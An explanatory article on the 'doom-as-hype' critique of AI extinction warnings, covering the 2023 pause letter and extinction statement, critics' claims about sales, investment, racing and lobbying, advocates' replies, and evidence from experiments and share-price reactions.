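# Do AI extinction warnings work as advertising? The doom-as-hype critique, its replies and the evidence

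## The 2023 extinction warnings and the critics' case against them

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans. Philosophers and computer scientists had issued such warnings for years, including Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but two short texts from the spring of 2023 made them front-page news.

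The earlier text is the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly on their own. The institute raised the prospect of machines that "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" alongside worries about propaganda and lost jobs. The letter lists 31,810 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose institute Mila announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in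 open letter* (2023).

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or a law. The statement made news because of who signed it. The signatories included five heads of companies then building large AI models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, also signed. CAIS noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not.

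So executives who sold AI were telling people that it might kill them. Other industries have done the opposite when faced with bad news about their products. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) describes how American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more evidence. He points out that even the nuclear power industry always played down the danger of its reactors.

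People who try to explain this oddity tend to mix up whether the warnings are true, why people give them and what effects they have. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a frightened scientist can give a true warning that also raises a company's value. The doom-as-hype critique is fundamentally about effects. It holds that extinction warnings, whatever their motive, promote AI companies, attract money and speed the race to build the technology.

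### Criti-hype and the reply to the pause letter

Critics had a word for this before either text appeared. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A company claims that its product can do something remarkable, and a critic who distrusts the company's ethics but not its engineering accepts the claim and warns of the danger. The public then hears the claim again from someone with no reason to flatter the company.

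*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on how American law should treat AI that cannot do what its makers promise, applies the idea to emotion AI, software that vendors say can read people's feelings. If campaigners object to its use on protesters without disputing that it works, they leave job applicants and criminal suspects unprotected. Worse, they reinforce the vendors' claim and may speed sales to employers and police.

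The word has since been used more broadly. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British anti-AI campaign Pull the Plug, uses it for exaggerated *self*-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. This broader use leaves out the critic's independence, which is why an outside critic can make a company's boast more credible and a chief executive can't. On Vinsel's original definition, the professors were probably the signers who helped the companies most in May 2023.

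Within days, researchers whose work the pause letter cited accused it of hype. The first reference in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, published a reply to the letter on 31 March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

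The critics instead focus on who is responsible for AI's harms. The Distributed AI Research Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says these harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A landlord and a software vendor have to answer for harm done by tenant-screening software, whereas nobody in particular has to answer for a digital mind that escapes everyone's control. Mitchell went further, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor.

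### Four effects the critics allege

Critics usually combine complaints about four separate effects. Each effect depends on a different series of steps and has a different weak point.

Two months before the CAIS statement, Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* column *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that a chief executive would keep saying in public how worried he was about his own product because doing so helps sell it. He thought a company selling fearsome power needn't worry about frightening customers away. In his account, the warnings make curious people try the service and, more important for revenue, lead corporate buyers to sign contracts because they fear what happens to firms that don't. Merchant took this second point from the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s and found that managers bought machines largely because they were afraid of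 missing out.

Both benefits depend on people inferring ability from danger. Few buyers can judge how capable a model is, so they use the maker's alarm as a rough measure. The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology that can wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The press also spreads the message for free, and Jones remarks that companies would pay dearly for a tenth of the coverage AI executives get.

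Merchant's evidence fits fear of job losses better than fear of extinction. He quotes Altman as "a little bit scared" of the technology, but he also relies on a working paper by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers, who estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19% of jobs. That estimate gives managers a clear reason to buy, since rivals may cut their payrolls first, but a warning that AI may kill everyone does not. The advertising effect of extinction warnings therefore depends almost entirely on people inferring that a dangerous technology must be a capable one, not on Noble's fear of missing out.

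In one version of the critique, the warnings are a pitch to investors. Serazio argues that AI is enormously expensive and its business model still speculative, so the companies have to persuade investors that the eventual prize justifies the spending. On this argument, the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing seems more powerful than a technology that might end the species. Jacobin argues that such a machine looks worth "a massive share of society's resources". This kind of pitch has an advantage over ordinary advertising because it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so a disappointing chatbot does not refute it.

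*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument premise by premise. It finds no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise in generative AI funding, which had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but the objection does not depend on who makes it. Since funding and warnings both rose after ChatGPT's release, the correlation is weak evidence that the warnings drove the funding. To support that claim, critics need a case in which a warning increased investment and the product did not.

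Developers or states race when they move faster than they think safe because they fear that a rival will get there first. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial blamed doomsday stories for feeding such a race between nations, with AI-powered weapons as its most dangerous product. The reasoning is that a technology able to kill everyone would presumably give whoever controlled it power over everyone else, so a government that believes the warning sees a prize as well as a threat. If that government also expects its rivals to continue regardless, it speeds up because stopping looks like surrender.

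Companies can also treat the danger of AI as a reason to build it. "The risk is the justification", Seymour writes in Jacobin, describing the argument that the conscientious must build dangerous AI before somebody worse does. He traces this argument to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, which its backers justified partly by fear of what Google-owned DeepMind might do.

This is the most painful of the four charges for people who give the warnings in earnest, because it means that their warnings add to the danger. It also requires a more convinced audience than the other charges do. A half-believed warning can sell software or shares, but a government is unlikely to reorganize its industrial policy around a danger it thinks is science fiction. And if the danger is imaginary, a race wastes money and may produce nasty weapons, but it does not bring extinction closer.

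**Lawmakers.** The last charge is that extinction warnings draw legislators' attention from present harms to future ones, and make the companies look like the only people competent to deal with those. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender gave the fullest early statement of this charge in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which *Scientific American* published in 2023. Their list of real harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They contrast these harms with the "toothless voluntary commitments" that the companies made to the White House in the summer of 2023 about the most significant risks. They also argue that corporate laboratories back up the fear with poor research papers that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

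The computer scientist Deborah Raji reached the same conclusion by arguing from values. In a post that Vice quoted in *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she asked why a problem has to threaten extinction before it matters, and said she was puzzled by the appetite for a "saving the world" story when people could "just help the next person". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice she thought the companies would rather not discuss whether people had consented to the use of their data, whether the systems were legal, or the false information the systems produce.

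Kayser-Bril comes closer to testing the critics' case. He reports that policy documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 list risks of AI but never mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the CAIS statement in a speech and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Some months afterwards she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject. This sequence suggests that the warnings influenced policy, but ChatGPT was also released between 2021 and 2023, and a politician may weaken a law for many reasons. Experiments can test the idea that attention is fixed, so that worrying more about the future means worrying less about the present.

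In a second version of the argument about competent guardians, which a researcher set out in The Conversation the day after the CAIS statement, the companies want strict rules. Almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was in published research, so competitors could copy it. A memo apparently leaked from Google read, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". Fear creates demand for regulation, and Altman suggested at the White House that the government license those it trusts to train AI models. Licences keep small competitors out, and Mostaque, who signed the statement, called them "a kinda moat". Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules shaped to protect the firms they are meant to restrain.

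These two versions are in tension. In Kayser-Bril's account, the companies use fear to escape binding law, and in The Conversation's, they use it to obtain binding law that hurts others more. One company could pursue both aims in different places. Vice noted that, a week before the statement, Altman had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over a draft duty to disclose copyrighted training data. But if a critic treats both a company's opposition to a law and its support for one as confirmation, no lobbying record could count against the critic's theory.

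### Advertising without bad faith

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the CAIS statement to a man shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't want to start, and called it "a form of bluffing". He then wrote in an email to a magazine that if he had to be as brief as the statement itself, he would just say: "They mean well. Most of them." Both remarks appear in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They are compatible if the first is about what the statement does and the second is about what its signers intend.

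Most of the careful critics allow that the people giving the warnings may be sincere, even if the warnings work as publicity. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Seymour does not doubt the good faith of the researchers he attacks. A 2023 New Lines Magazine article, *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, says that sounding the alarm kept Musk's name in the press and improved his image as a futurist, but adds that he might actually believe it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) tries to calm the quarrel between researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction risk. It still counts publicity, policy influence and investment among the benefits that companies get from extinction talk, but accepts that well-meaning people can provide these benefits unintentionally.

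If that is right, the critique can hold even if the warnings are sincere, and evidence that someone profited from them does not show that the person lied. Some critics do allege bad faith, which a rising share price cannot prove. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and Bender told Vice that it looked to her like a media stunt.

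The critics also disagree about whether there is any danger to warn about. Hanna and Bender think there is no danger of extinction. They describe language models as giant Magic 8 Balls, toys whose answers only seem to mean something. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so talk of a machine pursuing a hidden aim mistakes a regular output for a cause. These critics consider the warnings literally false advertising, and their remedy is to stop believing them. Their case depends on what the machines can do, so progress can weaken it. The systems of late 2026 can do a great deal that the ones Hanna and Bender described could not. Greater capability doesn't prove mortal danger, but it makes it harder to defend the charge that the warnings are inflated.

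Serazio, by contrast, grants that "the risks can be real" and objects to the warnings' commercial effect. Progress in AI does not weaken that position. But if the danger is real, silence could do harm too, possibly far more than some undeserved publicity for Anthropic would. A critic who takes this position needs to explain who should give the warning, and in what words, so that it informs the public without serving as advertising. Merchant partly does this when he tells readers to be nervous "for the right reasons", by which he mostly means bias, misinformation and devalued work.

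### The charge in 2026

By 2026 the companies had grown, their warnings had become more detailed and the critics had become less patient. In April the BBC published *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, which included criticism from Bender and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Bender's argument had barely changed since 2023. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab reports in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) that she complained of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and exploited labour.

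The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the practice a new name, "doom trolling", in a *New York Times* op-ed and again in *Dear AI Companies* on his own site. He was responding to *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He compared it to Ford issuing a report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and regretting that it could do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers existed. He argued that if AI companies believe their products may destroy the economy or the species, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

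Newport's dilemma challenges the companies' integrity, and it applies whether or not AI is dangerous. If a company believes the warning and keeps building anyway, Newport has shown that the company behaves badly, but the danger is as large as before. He wants AI companies to explain the benefits of their tools like ordinary makers of consumer products and to affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. If a company that believes the warning did this, the public would be worse informed.

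In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," rebutting in advance a critique that had become familiar. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The rebuttal persuaded few critics. Serazio replied in *Fortune*, a business magazine, that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose creations nobody else could understand, and had done so with such success that it now seemed to believe the story itself.

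On the left, Seymour, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, treats the warnings as a claim on society's wealth, and Pull the Plug has made the charge of hype part of its campaign against AI. On the right, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Like Hanna and Bender, he thought the fear served the company raising it, but he objected that it was burdening start-ups with unnecessary rules, while they think it has spared the industry the rules it needs.

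The attacks on Coxon were cruder. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, describes people "apparently on the right" who spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Marcus does not share Coxon's fear. He calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and thinks constant attention to them has made AI's actual harms worse. But he valued Coxon's posts because Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and could report what people there were thinking.

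## How pause advocates and signers of the statement reply

People who warn of extinction have several answers to the charge that they are advertising AI. Most of these answers are about their motives, which careful critics already allow may be good. Such an answer can be correct without addressing the warnings' alleged effects on sales, investment, racing and lawmaking.

### A worry older than the companies

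The crudest version of the critique is that AI executives made up the danger to promote their products. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, heard this so often that she wrote *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a year-by-year account of her own involvement. In 2008 she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the danger, because she wanted a clearer case for working on it. The next year she spent a few months staying with people who shared his worry, and found about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded later, in 2010, followed by OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In a 2016 survey of AI experts that Grace led, the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

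Grace's account settles who thought of the danger first, but few published critics dispute this. One reader commented under her post that the companies obviously hadn't invented the idea but might well be using it. Another argued that the idea suits a chief executive because it doesn't sound self-serving, yet implies that AI will be important enough to deserve all the investment.

The volunteer movement PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, makes the stronger claim in its *FAQ* that the companies only reacted to other people's warnings. It bases this on the order of events. Hinton left Google on 1 May 2023 to speak about the danger. Four days later PauseAI announced its first protest, outside OpenAI. According to PauseAI, OpenAI first mentioned extinction risk in a company post on 22 May. Altman doesn't fit this timeline, and PauseAI itself calls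 him an exception. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The fear was older than OpenAI's products, but it was part of the company's case for itself from the start.

### Who warns and who plays the danger down

Many of the people who warn of extinction have no AI to sell. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton gave up a job at Google. The academic David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the record at openparliament.ca. He granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but thought they were mostly desperate. In his view, they are frightened of what they are a few years from building and want somebody to stop the race, but don't expect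 anyone to.

Dylan Baker's phrase "self-serving hype" may describe a chief executive who signed the CAIS statement, but it fits a professor badly, so professors' signatures count against the claim that the warnings exist because they make money. The claim that the warnings work as advertising still stands, however, since criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense requires an independent critic.

A related reply is that if fear sold AI, the heads of the largest technology companies should have spread it, but most of them did the opposite. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals people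 at every kind of task. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told *The New Yorker* the same year that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

Huang's example shows that a company can make a fortune from AI without frightening anyone. It is weaker evidence about start-ups that have no profits and need billions of dollars, which are the companies critics mostly have in mind. Altman's record is more useful, and it's awkward for people defending the warnings. In June 2015 he joked that AI would probably end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". When a senator asked about his old blog post at a hearing in May 2023, he talked about jobs. That November he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and his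 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention the possibility.

A cynic would say that Altman used the fear of extinction to attract money and staff, then dropped it once it threatened to attract regulators. Alternatively, he may have believed it in 2015 and changed his mind, or taken advice from lawyers. Even people who think most warnings are sincere can accept the cynical explanation in his case. Whichever is true, by 2024 he seems to have thought that talk of extinction did OpenAI more harm than good, which supports PauseAI's view that such talk is bad for business. But we can't tell from this whether it helped when the company was young.

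The companies' paid advertising is mixed evidence too. Serazio, though a critic of the warnings, studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show people using AI to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. If doom were the best pitch, the companies would presumably have advertised it more. But in July 2026 Anthropic released a commercial about asking "hard questions" that, according to Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, hints that AI could kill everyone. So at least one frontier lab expected the danger to help its image. PauseAI's claim that virtually all companies play down risks to win customers and investment no longer holds for Anthropic.

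### What a resignation can prove

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because faking it would require a sacrifice. The first example that defenders of the warnings now cite is Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked there for four months, after a longer period at OpenAI, and Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. He therefore left without owning any, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

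That is true of Anthropic, but Axios also reports that he still holds equity in OpenAI. How much this matters depends on the disputed question of whether extinction warnings raise the value of AI companies. If they do, Coxon's posts made his OpenAI stake worth more. If they scare investors away, his posts hurt his own savings, and he gave up more than it seemed. His lost salary and Anthropic shares are better evidence because he gave those up either way.

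Some readers suspected a campaign. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. Paddo thinks this was an ordinary press embargo. The timing is weak evidence of Coxon's motives, because a sincere person who wanted to be heard would plan it as carefully as a cynic would.

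Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), backed Coxon the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

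Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon did by speaking. But his post is odd as publicity, because it admitted that his own field had not solved its main problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people widely saw the post as either a communications disaster or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Seymour, in Jacobin, calls it an officially sanctioned statement. Anthropic didn't disown it, and on 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

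PauseAI also applies the costly-signal argument to companies, asking whether OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its computing power to safety if it did not believe in the risks. But a pledge is weak evidence of belief until the company carries it out. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team meant to use that computing power, resigned in May 2024 and said, as quoted by paddo, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Resignations are better signals than corporate promises. Coxon's makes it hard to argue that everyone who gives these warnings is insincere, but it does not weaken Seymour's argument, which does not depend on bad faith.

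### Whether the danger is real

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the attention to motives is a mistake. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an answer on the book's website, they argue that studying executives' schemes can't show how a very intelligent machine would behave. The danger may be real whether talking about it makes or loses money. They say they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI and urged Amodei not to keep scaling up AI systems, so they have no wish to defend the companies.

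This argument is valid, and it refutes the claim that AI must be safe because its makers profit from calling it dangerous. But the same reasoning limits how the advocates can use Coxon's lost shares, which prove that he is sincere but not that his forecast is right. Yudkowsky and Soares do appeal to the number and standing of worried people, including Lina Khan, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15% while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission.

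Most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely partly on witnesses, so a witness's motives do matter, as does what the witness is in a position to know. Marcus valued Coxon's testimony about what his colleagues believed but thought some of Coxon's other points were outside his expertise.

The reply also does not answer the critics with the best arguments. Hanna, Bender and Seymour already argue about the technology itself, as Yudkowsky and Soares ask critics to do. Serazio's complaint does not depend on whether the danger is real.

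### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens among ordinary people. The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

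The researchers divided the participants randomly into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

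In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment they raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the effect was weaker in the third. The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

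This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed stock of worry. But a participant can rate every danger on a list highly, while a legislature has limited time and staff and has to choose. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, so their results can't show whether the CAIS statement changed lawmakers' agendas or moved investment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, reaches the same judgment and lists agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention among the open questions.

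### Asking for a ban

Pause advocates also argue that their warnings are unlikely to promote the technology because they call on governments to forbid it. PauseAI asks for an international treaty banning general AI systems more powerful than today's until developers can prove them safe and the public has democratic control over them. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. If governments agreed, frontier labs would lose the future products that account for much of their value.

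A company can give the same warning but draw a conclusion more comfortable for itself. In September 2026 Coxon wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. Four days later Amodei, who mostly agreed with him about the danger, published an essay arguing that companies should control their pace, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo compares the two texts and concludes that the men disagree about who should be in charge. Coxon's posts give readers no reason to buy from Anthropic, but Amodei's essay may well lead them to conclude that if somebody is going to build this technology, it should be Anthropic.

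The demand to stop is bad advertising only to the extent that people think governments might act on it. PauseAI, too, tells people that superintelligence might be months away, and an investor who thinks a treaty is hopeless can ignore the demand and remember the forecast. The demand also does little to answer the charge about racing, since a government may doubt that its rivals would sign.

Pause advocates have tried to keep their distance from the companies. In a post defending the simplicity of the word "pause", Maxime Fournes, an organizer in the movement, argues that building it around one plain demand makes it harder for hostile political interests to take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite thinking there was a significant chance that such companies' technology would destroy humanity's future. *The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that when he did,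 the pause campaigner Holly Elmore called him a "sellout". Carlsmith's choice also shows that someone can take the danger seriously and still go to work for a company that creates it.

Some of the best-known people warning of extinction have adopted part of the critics' case. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, written in response to Anthropic's public share offering, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build what it warns about. The signers include Soares and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, as well as Marcus, who thinks the extinction scenarios are absurd.

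## What investors did when they heard the warnings

Critics say that extinction warnings attract money. Investment records can help test that claim, but they are hard to interpret because a warning gives investors reasons to expect both higher and lower earnings. As the critics point out, danger suggests capability, and a very capable product should earn a lot. But a warning also makes it more likely that governments will restrict the product or that the public will turn against it, which would reduce its earnings.

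An example with invented numbers shows how a share price can rise or fall. Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth $400 if the company builds an extremely powerful system and is free to sell it, and $50 otherwise. Investors think the company has a 20% chance of building the system and that, if it does, there is a 10% chance that governments will ban the sale. The chance that the company builds the system and can sell it is therefore 20% × 90%, or 18%, and the share is worth 0.18 × $400 + 0.82 × $50 = $113.

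The chief executive then warns of extinction. Investors decide the technology is closer than they thought and raise the first figure to 30%. The effect on the price depends on how much they raise the second figure.

| Invented case | Chance of building it | Chance of a ban | Chance of the good outcome | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 20% | 10% | 18% | $113 |
| After it, if a ban looks unlikely | 30% | 20% | 24% | $134 |
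| After it, if a ban looks plausible | 30% | 50% | 15% | $102.50 |

The same warning raises the share price by 19% in one case and lowers it by 9% in the other. The two effects cancel out when investors put the chance of a ban at 40%. An investor who believes the engineers and expects politicians to do nothing should buy.

The risk of extinction itself hardly affects the share price. No investment is worth anything to its owner if everyone is dead, so an investor who becomes more afraid of extinction has nothing safer to buy. The fear would still lower the price slightly, because extinction would remove some of the futures in which the company succeeds. If investors in the second case thought that one such system in ten would kill everyone, the share would be worth about $127 relative to other investments, instead of $134. Fear of extinction might also raise interest rates, since people who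 expect no future have less reason to save, but so many other things affect interest rates that this would be hard to detect. A high share price is therefore poor evidence that investors think the warnings are false.

### Models too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version of it. The company said it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages. By November, when it released the full model, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In July, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in the company. The timing fits the critics' argument, but Microsoft also gained a large cloud computing customer,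 and nobody has shown that the caution over GPT-2 affected the deal.

Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that a general release would be dangerous, and it gave access to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first. By the start of June Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a funding round that valued it at about $965 billion, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

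An analyst at Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, writes in *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* that Anthropic has cornered the market in models "too good for public consumption", and that this creates a "flywheel of marketing and FOMO" leading to a share sale. The analyst thus extends to investors the fear of missing out that Merchant saw in corporate buyers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that some observers had the same suspicion about Anthropic's warning on self-improving AI, which appeared shortly before the company expected to go public.

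Sales growth explains the valuation at least as well. Anthropic said in May that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculates that the new valuation was 20.5 times that figure. When Anthropic raised money in February, before it announced Mythos, it reported a valuation of $380 billion and a revenue rate of $14 billion a year, a multiple of about 27. Its value grew to about two and a half times the February figure while its sales more than tripled, so investors paid less for each dollar of sales after the Mythos announcement. If the alarm had added a premium, one would expect them to have paid more. The alarm could still have had some effect, because multiples usually shrink as companies grow, and Mythos' fame may have brought in some of the new customers.

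Mythos was also more capable than a sceptic would have guessed from the GPT-2 episode. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it soon after the announcement and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, though it failed on most attempts. Investors who knew this did not need to infer the model's ability from Anthropic's alarm. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it worried about spam, and Anthropic withheld Mythos because it worried about hacking. Neither company withheld its model over a risk of extinction, so even a proven effect on funding would be only indirect evidence about extinction warnings.

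### The first trading day after the call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing the development of frontier models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. When markets opened on Monday, investors sold shares in the companies that supply the AI industry. Nvidia closed 3.3% lower, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) lost about 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, fell sharply, according to Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026).

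But some of the biggest AI companies gained. In early trading, Alphabet (Google's parent) rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4% (Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Some coverage exaggerated the split. The summary at the top of Tiarsmith (2026), *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*, presents Meta's 7% gain and Nvidia's 8% loss as reactions to the weekend's statements, but the article itself reports them as weekly moves.

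Economists measure reactions like this with an event study, which compares a share's move after some news with the move they would have expected without it. They first use past prices to estimate the share's beta, which is how strongly it usually follows the market. On the day of the news, the expected return is roughly beta times the market's return. Subtracting this from the actual return gives the abnormal return, which the news might explain.

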